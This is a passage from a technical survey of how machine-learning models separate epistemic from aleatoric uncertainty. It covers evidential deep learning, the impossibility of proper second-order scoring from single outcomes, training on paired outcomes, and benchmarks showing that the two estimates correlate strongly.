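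Young tried the test at an input of 8, with 8,000 simulated datasets of 2 points and 8,000 of 24 points. For the two processes that are identical within the range of the data, the test rejected the hypothesis in none of 10 runs. It rejected the hypothesis in all 10 runs for a pair that is distinguishable within that range because one process's outputs have four times the variance of the other's.

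The test can show that ignorance is reducible, but not that it is irreducible. If the mutual information stays flat, the data may just be removing the ignorance slowly. For a third pair of processes, which differ in how smooth their curves are, the mutual information rose until about 12 points and then declined. Comparing the mutual information at 2 and 12 points would have missed that these processes can be told apart.

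The test can also lack power. Its threshold was 0.021 nats, more than the entire mutual information at an input of 4. With the same settings, the test could not have rejected the hypothesis there even if the data had removed all the ignorance. More simulated datasets would lower the threshold.

The test is also limited because it needs a reliable value for the mutual information. Young computes this value exactly from known candidates, but a designer who knows the candidates can often check directly whether they make different predictions about the available data. For an ordinary trained network, the value would have to be estimated from something like ensemble disagreement, which Young argues is unreliable. Young considers it an open question whether any weaker test could work for such a network.

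### Reducible by some data

Young expects the objection that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman offer some support for this reading. They refer to "additional information" and give the example of someone who does not know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail, which a dictionary would settle.

When they define "reducible" more precisely, they assume that the learner sees more data from the same source. If the trips a robot learns from and the trips it must predict all come from a source that never sends it south, it never has to predict a trip south. Young's conflict arises only for predictions outside the range of the data, but designers of safe systems often care most about those predictions.

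Kendall and Gal also make an exception for data unlike the training set, and their results show why it is needed. In the depth task, training on four times as many outdoor images reduced the epistemic variance on indoor scenes from 15.0 to 4.87, but in the labelling task the same increase slightly raised their epistemic measure, from 0.0109 to 0.0118.

Young answers that the objection abandons the stated definition and makes reducibility depend on an acquisition class. Young adds that common practice still relies on the narrow reading. For example, researchers support their estimators by showing that the estimates shrink as the training set grows, and at least one evidential method builds this shrinkage into its formula. A correct estimator for the south corridor would fail this check because its estimate should stay at 1 bit.

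Young also criticizes systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more data from the usual source. This criticism does not fit active learning well, because the method of Houlsby and colleagues selects the uncertain input itself for labelling. Here that would mean a trip south, which is the observation the robot needs. The criticism does apply when the inputs available for labelling include no trips south, or when a safety rule keeps the robot from going there.

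Defenders of the definition also have to limit what counts as "some data". If every possible observation counts, aleatoric uncertainty is also reducible, since a forecaster could film a coin in mid-air or wait for it to land. They could allow only observations that help predict the outcome by revealing J. If such observations can reveal J completely, the definition and the measure agree.

Under this objection, epistemic uncertainty can still be defined as ignorance that evidence could remove. But high epistemic uncertainty is no longer a reason to collect more data of the usual kind, and that practical advice was part of the definition's appeal. A designer who reads "1 bit, epistemic" for the south corridor could spend a year's budget on trips north and learn nothing about the south corridor. To plan well, the designer needs a separate figure for each kind of data the robot could collect.

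### Parameters that no data can settle

Some uncertainty about a neural network's weights remains even when the inputs can be chosen without restriction. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer of units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the order of the weights but not the network's predictions. A network with five distinct hidden units therefore has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equivalent arrangements, and observations of inputs and outcomes cannot distinguish between them.

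Spare units make the number of equivalent arrangements infinite. Suppose the true function is max(0, x), which needs one unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. A network with two units can give one of them incoming and outgoing weights of 0.8 and the other weights of 0.6. Their outputs add up to

0.64 max(0, x) + 0.36 max(0, x) = max(0, x).

The squared weights add up to 2 in both networks, so the usual penalty on large weights does not favor either. The units can also split the output into any other shares c and 1 − c, with weights of √c and √(1 − c). Rügamer derives the posterior distribution over these shares. With a single input, as here, each unit's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, even with unlimited data.

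Rügamer confirmed the main predictions on simulated data from a network with five hidden units, using training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. When the fitted model also had five hidden units, its predictions converged to the true function as the data grew, but the variance of the weights across equivalent arrangements stayed constant. In wider models, the shares closely followed the predicted distribution.

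Rügamer counts this leftover variance as epistemic uncertainty. Under the standard formulas it adds no epistemic uncertainty, because all the arrangements make the same predictions and the mutual information is therefore zero. In the south corridor, by contrast, the ignorance affects the prediction and one observation would remove it. An agent that only needs to predict outcomes doesn't need to know which arrangement is correct. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise warn against using the entropy of a model's parameters to measure reducible uncertainty, because different parameters can give the same predictions.

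The leftover variance does matter to methods that work on the weights directly. For example, some methods for learning a series of tasks estimate how important each weight is to earlier tasks and limit how much the important ones can change. Rügamer found that variance from equivalent arrangements distorted these estimates and made the limits too tight. He also found that correcting for it helped the network adapt to new tasks.

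## Whether beliefs about probabilities can be trained and scored from outcomes

Every measure discussed so far needs a second-order distribution as its input. Evidential methods train a single network to output this distribution in one pass, which avoids the computation that Bayesian methods and ensembles require. But the training data contain only outcomes, and a short proof shows that a network can't learn from single outcomes how much uncertainty to assign to a probability.

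### Networks that output a second-order distribution

For a problem with K classes, an evidential network outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which specify a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of K probabilities that sum to one. If S is the sum of the αs, the average probability of class k is αₖ/S, and a larger S means a narrower distribution. For a coin, setting both αs to 1 treats every probability of heads as equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, each head adds 1 to one α and each tail adds 1 to the other, so both equal 6 after 5 heads and 5 tails. Because each flip raises S by 1, researchers read S as an amount of evidence.

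The training loss for an outcome y usually has the form

average loss of the candidates on y + λ × KL(reported distribution ‖ uniform distribution).

The first term averages the loss over candidates p drawn from the reported distribution. A 2018 method by Sensoy and co-authors uses squared error as the loss for each candidate, and several other methods use −log p(y). The second term penalizes narrow reports, and the designer chooses its weight λ.

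Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to numerical outcomes such as the torque on a robot's joint. Their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which specify a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Each draw from it is a mean μ and a variance σ², and these describe one normal distribution over outcomes. Amini and colleagues define

- prediction = γ
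- aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)
- epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

Their loss is the negative log-probability of the outcome, averaged over all values of μ and σ², plus λ|y − γ|(2ν + α). The factor 2ν + α is their measure of total evidence, so the same prediction error adds more to the loss when total evidence is higher. On nine benchmark datasets, their network matched or beat ensembles of five on the log-probability of unseen outcomes. It took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with about 3.5 for the ensembles.

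### Why outcomes are enough for a first-order forecast

Ordinary forecasts can be learned from outcomes because proper scoring rules exist for them. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and a network reports q. With squared error, the loss is (1 − q)² for heads and q² for tails, and its expected value is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The expected loss is lowest when the reported probability q is 0.7, the true probability. No single flip has the value 0.7, but the average loss over many flips approaches the expected loss, so training pushes q towards 0.7.

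A network that processes images or sensor data rarely receives the same input twice. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that one outcome per input does not determine a probability without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that similar inputs have similar probabilities, so outcomes at neighbouring inputs can substitute for repeated outcomes at the same input.

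To learn a second-order distribution in the same way, a network would need a sample of true probabilities for the same input. Bengs and colleagues argue that no such sample can exist, because the true probability at a given input is a constant.

### Beliefs with the same average

Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the second-order distribution R when the outcome is y. A forecaster whose actual belief is Q expects the loss

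average over p from Q of [Σ p(y) L(R, y)] = Σ p̄(y) L(R, y),

where p̄ is the average of Q and Σ is a sum over outcomes. The right-hand side contains nothing about Q except its average. For a coin, someone who knows that it is fair, someone with the uniform belief and someone with the two-point belief all have an average of one half. Each of them therefore expects ½L(R, heads) + ½L(R, tails) from any report R.

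Under a strictly proper loss, each of the three would minimize their expected loss only by reporting their true beliefs. But all three expect the same loss from any given report, so the same reports are best for all of them, even though their beliefs differ. Therefore no loss computed from single outcomes is strictly proper for second-order beliefs.

A loss can still be proper if other reports only tie with the honest one, but then each of the three honest reports must be a best report for all three people. For example, someone who knows that the coin is fair and someone who is completely ignorant about it could swap reports, and neither would lose anything.

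A designer could restore strictness by allowing only one report for each average, such as a Dirichlet distribution with S fixed at 12. The designer's choice of S, rather than anything the network had learned, would then determine the spread of the report.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) prove the stronger claim that, for classification, a loss is not even proper if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the loss is almost continuous and is lower for one report than for another exactly when the first gives the actual outcome a higher average probability.

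This part of the theorem is false for problems with two outcomes. One counterexample is a loss that applies squared error to the report's average, m, and ignores its spread. This loss meets the condition, and its expected value is (m − p̄)² + p̄(1 − p̄). An honest report minimizes that value, so the loss is proper, though not strictly proper. The logarithmic loss of the average is a counterexample for any number of outcomes, if the loss can be infinite when an outcome occurs that had zero probability in the report.

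The error in the proof is in its example of a case where a dishonest report scores better than an honest one. The example compares an honest report that gives heads an average probability m with a report of "certainly tails", and it requires m to be below a threshold. But the threshold depends on m. For squared error it is m/2, so no positive m can be below it. The version published at ICML contains the same theorem and proof.

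The other condition is harmless but weak. For two outcomes, it means that some report has a lower loss than another whichever outcome occurs, so nobody whose belief matched the second report would give it. Bengs and colleagues have in mind losses that penalize narrow reports, which do meet this condition. They conclude that their results don't completely exclude a strictly proper loss, but the argument from averages does exclude one, as long as two permitted reports can have the same average.

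### What sets the reported spread

Since single outcomes don't determine the spread, some other part of the training must. Without the penalty, the spread simply collapses. If a network reports a Dirichlet distribution for a coin with average m, the average squared error of its candidates on an outcome y, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is

(m − y)² + m(1 − m)/(S + 1).

The last term is the variance of the reported distribution. It shrinks as S grows, whatever the outcome, so the loss is lowest when S is infinite. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens for every convex loss, including squared error and logarithmic loss. The network's reported distribution therefore expresses complete certainty about the coin's bias after ten flips, or even after one.

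The penalty prevents the collapse but puts an arbitrary spread in its place. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the network should report. With logarithmic loss, the best report at an input where class k has true probability ηₖ is the Dirichlet distribution with

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ.

This is the belief of someone who began with the uniform distribution and then saw 1/λ outcomes in exactly the true proportions. The size of the training set appears nowhere in the formula. For a fair coin, a perfectly trained network gives the following figures:

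| Weight λ | Equivalent number of flips | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |

With λ at 0.1, a network trained on a million flips therefore outputs the belief of someone who has seen ten. The expected entropy also depends on λ, although the true aleatoric uncertainty of a fair coin is 1 bit whatever λ is. λ can also distort the forecast. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the αs are 10 and 2, which gives a forecast of 0.83 instead of the correct 0.9.

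Shen and colleagues confirmed the pattern on real images. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose but the mutual information stayed almost constant. A robot that used this mutual information in an uncertainty penalty would keep avoiding the new corridor no matter how many supervised trips it made, unless someone changed λ.

Their analysis also corrects the 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues, which claimed that too large a λ keeps the spread from vanishing and too small a λ makes the network certain from the start. The proofs of both claims treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, the penalty on such a distribution is infinite for any λ above zero, so the network is never completely certain. The claim about small values is therefore false, and the claim about large values extends to every λ above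 zero.

A simulation in the same 2022 paper fits neither account well. Bengs and colleagues computed the best report for up to 100,000 flips of a fair coin, using squared error. With λ at 1, the entropy of the reported distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for the uniform distribution. It was 6.53 bits both for 100 flips with λ at 0.1 and for 10,000 flips with λ at 10. The entropy depended almost entirely on the ratio of λ to the number of flips, at least for values of λ of 0.1 or more. We would expect this if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, whereas the loss in the paper applies it once per example.

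The difference matters because a penalty applied once behaves like a prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. Setting λ to one over the number of flips has the same effect, and with logarithmic loss it gives exactly the Bayesian posterior for the coin. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering λ as the data grow, but object that the designer would again be controlling the uncertainty from outside. Networks pose a further difficulty because only some of the training examples bear on a particular input. Some evidential methods estimate how much training data lies near each input and compute the αs from that. Shen and colleagues found that these estimates may work poorly even for inputs with a moderate number of dimensions.

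### One forecast, many splits

The ambiguity is easier to see for numerical outcomes. Averaging a normal distribution over a normal-inverse-gamma distribution for its μ and σ² gives a Student's t distribution, which is like a normal distribution but has heavier tails. It has three parameters: a centre γ, a squared width β(1 + ν)/(να), and 2α degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are. The network outputs four numbers (γ, ν, α and β), so it can change ν and β together without changing the forecast. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, identify this as the basic flaw in the method.

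For example, all of these outputs with α = 3 give the same t distribution, with a squared width of 4 and a total variance of 6:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.55 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

No set of single outcomes can favor one row over another. The epistemic share is always 1/(1 + ν), and only the penalty affects ν. The penalty is smaller when ν is smaller, so it favors the top row and pushes the epistemic share towards 1. The benchmark results of Amini and colleagues can't reveal this problem, because the log-probability of unseen outcomes depends only on the t distribution.

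The method often gives plausible results, with high epistemic uncertainty where there are no data. To explain this, Meinert and colleagues tracked 50 networks as they trained on 1,000 points from a cubic curve, with noise of standard deviation 3. The penalty on ν is proportional to the size of the error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve, mostly in the first rounds of training. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The aleatoric estimate should have been 3 everywhere but peaked at about 0.7, while the width of the t distribution came close to 3.

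Meinert and colleagues propose using that width as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic estimate. This corrects the aleatoric estimate when the model fits well. The epistemic estimate is still a rule of thumb, and they say only its relative size is meaningful.

### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for judging the reported spread. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary network on each. They use the distribution of these networks' predictions at an input as the reference for epistemic uncertainty at that input.

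One experiment simulated a yes-or-no outcome whose probability varied between 0.5 and 0.9, with training inputs covering only half of the test range. The reference uncertainty came from 100 resampled training sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Evidential networks without a penalty showed almost no uncertainty at any training-set size. Adding a penalty widened their margins, but these still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty's weight, λ, from 0 to 0.5 did not bring the margins much closer to the reference.

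Jürgens and colleagues also tested losses that average the candidates before scoring them. Such a loss gives the same score to all reports with the same average. Accordingly, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights ended with widely varying αs. Adding a penalty reduced the variation. They describe the penalty's weight, λ, as setting a budget for the total uncertainty over the training examples, which the network distributes among them.

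Their reference has limits, and they don't present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It is centred on the average prediction of networks over all possible training sets, but a real learner has only one training set. After one flip of a fair coin, for example, the best-fitting estimate of the bias is either 0 or 1, so the reference is the two-point belief, which nobody should want a learner to report. The comparison is more informative with 1,000 examples, and a method whose margins barely change with the amount of data fails by any reasonable standard.

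Evidential networks can still pick out unfamiliar inputs, since that task needs only a ranking. Shen and colleagues show that the training closely resembles an existing detection method that pushes one output up on familiar data and down on unfamiliar data. Detection on a standard image collection improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which fits this explanation because a smaller λ trains the network toward a larger S on familiar images. But a correct ranking isn't enough for an uncertainty penalty, because its size matters when it is added to an estimated cost.

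### Two flips of the same coin

The proof assumes that each report meets one outcome. If the same coin is flipped twice, beliefs with the same average make different forecasts. Given a bias p, the chance of two heads is p², so a forecaster gives two heads the average of p²:

| Belief about the coin | One head | Two heads | Variance of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
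| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last column, the chance of two heads minus the square of the chance of heads on one toss, is the epistemic part of the variance split. A forecast for pairs is an ordinary first-order forecast with four possible results, so a strictly proper scoring rule can train it. Two outcomes per input are therefore enough for the variance split.

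Pairs of flips don't determine the whole second-order distribution. A belief with half its weight on a bias of 0.21 and half on 0.79 has the same average and variance as the uniform belief, so both give the same forecast for a pair. They also give the same forecast for three flips, but differ slightly for four. The chance of four heads is 0.200 under the uniform belief and 0.194 under the other. With k flips of each coin, we can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, where p is the coin's bias. No fixed number of these averages determines the entropy split exactly, but more flips per coin allow a closer approximation.

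Which beliefs such data can test depends on how the flips are spread across coins. Flipping one coin a million times reveals its bias but gives little evidence about how biases vary among coins from the same factory. That variation can be measured by flipping 1,000 coins twice each, even though two flips reveal little about any one coin. If the factory makes every bias equally often, about 333 of the coins will show two heads, compared with about 250 if all its coins are fair. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

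The probability at one input is a constant, but it varies among inputs that a network can't tell apart. The distribution of true probabilities within such a group is a fact about the world, and repeated outcomes provide information about it. This qualifies the argument by Bengs and colleagues that nobody can sample from a second-order distribution.

### Training and checking with pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of independent outcomes for the same input, giving it one outcome while it predicts the other. If the model already has the true probabilities, the first outcome doesn't help it predict the second, so a change in its prediction means it was missing something about that input.

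Suppose half of the floors a robot crosses are wet and its camera can't distinguish them from the dry ones. As in the sensor example, the probability of a violation is 0.95 on a wet floor and 0.05 on a dry one. After one violation on a particular floor, the correct forecast of a violation on another trip over it rises from 0.5 to 0.905. The epistemic variance is the probability of the first violation times this increase, or 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.2025. This equals the figure for ensemble B, but it comes from recorded outcomes and doesn't depend on the members of an ensemble being right.

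Johnson and colleagues prove that predicting pairs well in this sense is equivalent to second-order calibration. Ordinary calibration means that, among inputs given a 70% forecast, the event happens 70% of the time. Second-order calibration also requires the reported variance to match the actual variance of the true probabilities within each group of inputs that the model treats alike. They use this to derive margins of error for the true probability at an input.

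Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, generalize the idea from pairs to k outcomes per input. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs where it reports a given second-order distribution, the true outcome distributions vary in that way. The predictor's expected entropy then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those inputs. This guarantee holds without any assumption about the source of the data. They also show how to use inputs with k outcomes each to test a predictor for higher-order calibration or to correct one that lacks it. The same test applies to Bayesian networks and ensembles.

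Both guarantees are about averages over groups of inputs. In the example, a report of "half the floors at 0.05, half at 0.95" is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't learn from it which kind of floor is ahead. Calibration also doesn't guarantee anything about inputs from outside the source of the pairs, such as the south corridor if the robot repeats only trips north.

### What counts as a repeat

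Some trials can be repeated under the same conditions. A designer can reset a simulator to the same state and run it with new random numbers. Several people can label the same photograph without seeing one another's answers. A factory robot can return a part to the same position and retry the same grip, if the first attempt didn't damage the part. But a patient can't go through the same illness twice from the same starting point, and a delivery robot won't meet the same crowd of pedestrians again.

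Even where repeats are possible, the result depends on what stays the same between them. Suppose the floor of a single corridor is wet on half of all days, with the same violation rates as above. The designer could pair two trips on different days, two trips on the same day, or two runs of an exact simulation that reuses its random numbers:

| What stays the same | Chance of two violations | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
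|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The corridor and the wetness of the floor | 0.4525 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Everything, including the random numbers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three rows are correct, because uncertainty about a condition counts as epistemic when that condition is held fixed. In practice, the designer decides which facts about the trip are held fixed by choosing the pairs. A designer who means to pair trips whose conditions vary independently, but records both on the same wet afternoon, will report some aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

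### Accepting a prior

Without repeated observations of the same input, the spread of a belief has to come from assumptions. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution is "necessarily Bayesian" and requires a prior. Their conclusion holds for a single system observed once, but the pair methods show that it is too strong for a large population of inputs that allow repeated observations.

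For a coin, the choice of prior matters little after enough flips. Suppose one forecaster starts with a uniform belief and another starts as if 9 heads and 9 tails had already come up. After 5 heads in 10 real flips, the standard deviations of their beliefs are 0.139 and 0.090. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, both are about 0.016. In an evidential network, the prior's effect doesn't fade this way because training applies the penalty again for every example, as if each one had its own prior.

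Shen and colleagues recommend getting the second-order distribution from several models trained on random subsets of the data. They then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of those models' predictions for each input. The impossibility proof does not apply because the network is trained on a set of probabilities for each input instead of a single outcome. In their tests, the network's epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images and its own mistakes. Training takes more computation, and the network's spread can be no more trustworthy than that of the original models.

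A prior keeps its influence wherever the data provide no information. The robot had 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about the south corridor because it gave the beam a 50% chance. A robot that started at 10% would have 0.47 bits, and no number of trips north would bring the two figures closer together.

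## Whether the two estimates separate in experiments

A method may give useful estimates of both uncertainties even without a guarantee about its second-order distribution. Experiments usually test this by changing one factor at a time. Adding noise to the outcomes should change only the aleatoric estimate, and adding training data or testing on unfamiliar inputs should change only the epistemic one.

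Even a perfect estimator would fail part of this test. Suppose a robot measures a constant torque n times, the noise has a known variance s², and the robot starts with almost no idea of the torque. By Bayes' rule, its epistemic variance is then s²/n. After 100 measurements, the epistemic variance is 0.01 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.04 if the noise variance is 4. More noise therefore raises the epistemic variance as well as the aleatoric variance, because each measurement gives less information about the torque.

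A fairer test changes one true quantity and holds the other fixed. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 and the robot takes 400 measurements instead of 100, the epistemic variance stays at 0.01, and a sound estimate of it shouldn't change. Toure and Stephens describe a proof from 2026 that two estimates are properly separate exactly when each follows its own true quantity and is unaffected by changes in the other. This is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true quantities.

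### Changing the data and the noise

Wimmer and colleagues ran the simple version of the test on the entropy split. They used ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws other networks from a normal distribution around its weights. First they varied the share of the training images they trained on from 1% to 100%. The epistemic estimate generally fell as the share grew, as it should. But in three of four combinations of method and image dataset, the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell, although the images were equally noisy throughout.

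They then added noise by shrinking the images, at one setting to 3 by 3 pixels, and by making the classes overlap in separate simulated data. The aleatoric estimate rose, while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed low and nearly constant, even where accuracy collapsed. This result would pass the simple test, but Wimmer and colleagues count it against the formulas because a network that learns from almost unreadable images should also be less sure of the probabilities, a view the torque example supports.

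In another experiment, the networks learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then received nearly square ones. The ensemble gave mostly aleatoric uncertainty, as Wimmer and colleagues expected, while the Laplace approximation gave mostly epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace result was arguably better, because any rectangle that isn't exactly square has a definite label, and the networks had trained only on clear cases, which don't establish exactly where the boundary lies. For irregular polygons, which belong to neither class, almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation, while both estimates rose with the ensemble.

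For numerical outcomes, the aleatoric estimate can also fail by staying constant. ICLR Blogposts quote a 2022 paper by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, who found that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, particularly in regression, where models gave constant noise levels. A constant estimate would pass the simple test because unfamiliar inputs don't change it, but it would be wrong if the true noise were different for those inputs. For example, a robot that has only driven slowly has no data on how much its braking varies at high speed.

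### Two rankings that nearly coincide

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the largest early study to compare the two estimates directly, applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. It measured the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

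They also tested each estimate on the task meant for the other. To test for epistemic uncertainty, they mixed ordinary photographs with corrupted ones and checked which estimate was higher on the corrupted ones. The aleatoric estimate almost always did better. To test for aleatoric uncertainty, they compared the estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same photograph. The epistemic estimate did notably well on this test.

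The first of these tests may not isolate epistemic uncertainty, because blur both makes a photograph unfamiliar to a network trained on sharp ones and removes information. Wimmer and colleagues treated low resolution as noise because of this loss of information. An aleatoric estimate that rises on a blurred photograph may therefore be correct. Mucsányi and colleagues used mild corruptions, and they acknowledge that stronger ones might change how people label the images.

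The correlations themselves are harder to explain away. Part of the cause may be arithmetic. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, and both estimates come from those same probabilities. With two classes, the score is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose an ensemble has two members whose log-odds always differ by 1:

| Members' log-odds | Members' probabilities | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
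|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.96 bits | 0.044 bits |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.92 and 0.97 | 0.29 bits | 0.008 bits |

The members disagree equally in log-odds in both rows, but converting log-odds to probabilities shrinks the differences near 0 and 1, so both estimates fall. If disagreement in log-odds varies little from image to image, the two estimates will rank the images in almost the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect something similar and propose computing the two estimates from different parts of the network.

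The problem also occurs with data other than photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates for one of its models. An agent like the one in the lava maze, which avoids noisy states and seeks out states it knows little about, would struggle with such estimates, because the penalty for noise and the bonus for ignorance would be largest in the same states.

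### How much correlation to expect

Defenders of the split can reply that the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties are correlated too. People photograph ambiguous objects less often than clear ones, so a network is trained on fewer examples of them and should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) accepts this argument but argues that the correlation should be low.

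Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure how much of the correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable. They computed each method's epistemic estimate with a closely related formula and replaced its aleatoric estimate with the entropy of human labels. The rank correlation was still positive but fell to at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. For one method on CIFAR-10, it was 0.39 with the human labels and above 0.99 with the method's own aleatoric estimate. They conclude that the extreme correlations come from the formulas, not the images.

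The comparison supports that conclusion, but 0.45 is not a reliable ceiling. Many photographs have identical label entropies, and these ties lower the correlation. On ImageNet, almost every method's best uncertainty estimate had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same labels, so an epistemic estimate that reaches 0.45 tracks human disagreement about as well as the best estimates do. Ignorance and ambiguity may occur together, or the epistemic estimate may be picking up ambiguity by mistake. We can't tell which from this correlation.

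The 2026 proof that Toure and Stephens describe supports the defenders more strongly. It implies that sound estimates must be highly correlated where noise and difficulty occur together, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that the estimates are unsound.

ICLR Blogposts treats the entanglement as partly conceptual, citing Gruber and co-authors, who argue that even a linear model's total uncertainty can't be divided into a sum. This is true of the width of the model's prediction interval, which in the torque example is proportional to s√(1 + 1/n). But the variance is s² + s²/n, the sum of a noise term and an ignorance term. The ignorance term depends on the noise, but it is still a separate quantity because taking more measurements shrinks it without changing the noise term.

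### Methods meant to restore the separation

Several groups have since built methods whose estimates are less correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues found a pair of existing methods whose estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.15. They used an ordinary network's uncertainty as the aleatoric estimate and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, for the epistemic estimate. However, the Mahalanobis method had been trained on corrupted images of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions became more severe.

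*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The aleatoric part is trained to predict ambiguity in the labels, and the epistemic part to predict reducible error. This substantially lowered the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among the regression methods it compares. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a paper on tracking objects in video, the correlation was 0.048.

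A low correlation between the two estimates is, by itself, weak evidence that they separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated, and if the true quantities are correlated, uncorrelated estimates cannot both be accurate. A more informative result is that the structural method's aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among annotators, while its epistemic estimate responded more to errors and to the amount of data.

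*JUCAL* adjusts the two parts of an existing ensemble's uncertainty with two constants. The first divides every member's scores, which makes all the predictions more or less extreme. The second multiplies each member's distance from the average score, which makes the members disagree more or less. *JUCAL* picks the pair that gives the averaged forecast the best logarithmic score on held-out data.

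Increasing the training data from 10% to 100% lowered the epistemic estimate on all six text-classification tasks for ensembles of 50, and on five of the six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic fall. Wimmer and colleagues had looked for this pattern and mostly not found it. The experiments varied the amount of data but not the noise, so they cover only half of the test.

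JUCAL also improves forecasts, cutting the logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods, but a better forecast doesn't establish a better split. In ensemble B, the members predict 0.05 and 0.95, and halving their distance from the average score moves them to 0.19 and 0.81. The forecast is still 0.5, so the loss is unchanged, but the mutual information falls from 0.71 to 0.31 bits and the expected entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.69 bits. Dividing all the scores by two would have the same effect. JUCAL therefore has to fit its constants on other inputs, where they do change the forecast, and applying them to this one assumes that they suit it.

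### Questions with several right answers

The problem is more acute for language models, because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two sets of ambiguous questions for which they knew the true distribution of answers. Existing estimators that had performed well on questions with a single answer did little better than chance on these.

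Tomov and colleagues also explain this theoretically. If a question has one right answer and a model divides its probability equally between two, the division must come from epistemic uncertainty, so total uncertainty works well as a measure of it. But an equal division can be exactly right when a question is ambiguous, as when half the people who ask when a film came out mean one country and half mean another. A benchmark without ambiguity therefore can't show whether an estimator separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

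Grünefeld and colleagues propose estimates that need only one network. Their epistemic estimate is the squared length of the prediction's gradient, which measures how much small changes to the weights would alter the prediction. Their aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability. On small problems where they could approximate the full posterior closely, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.99 with the reference value.

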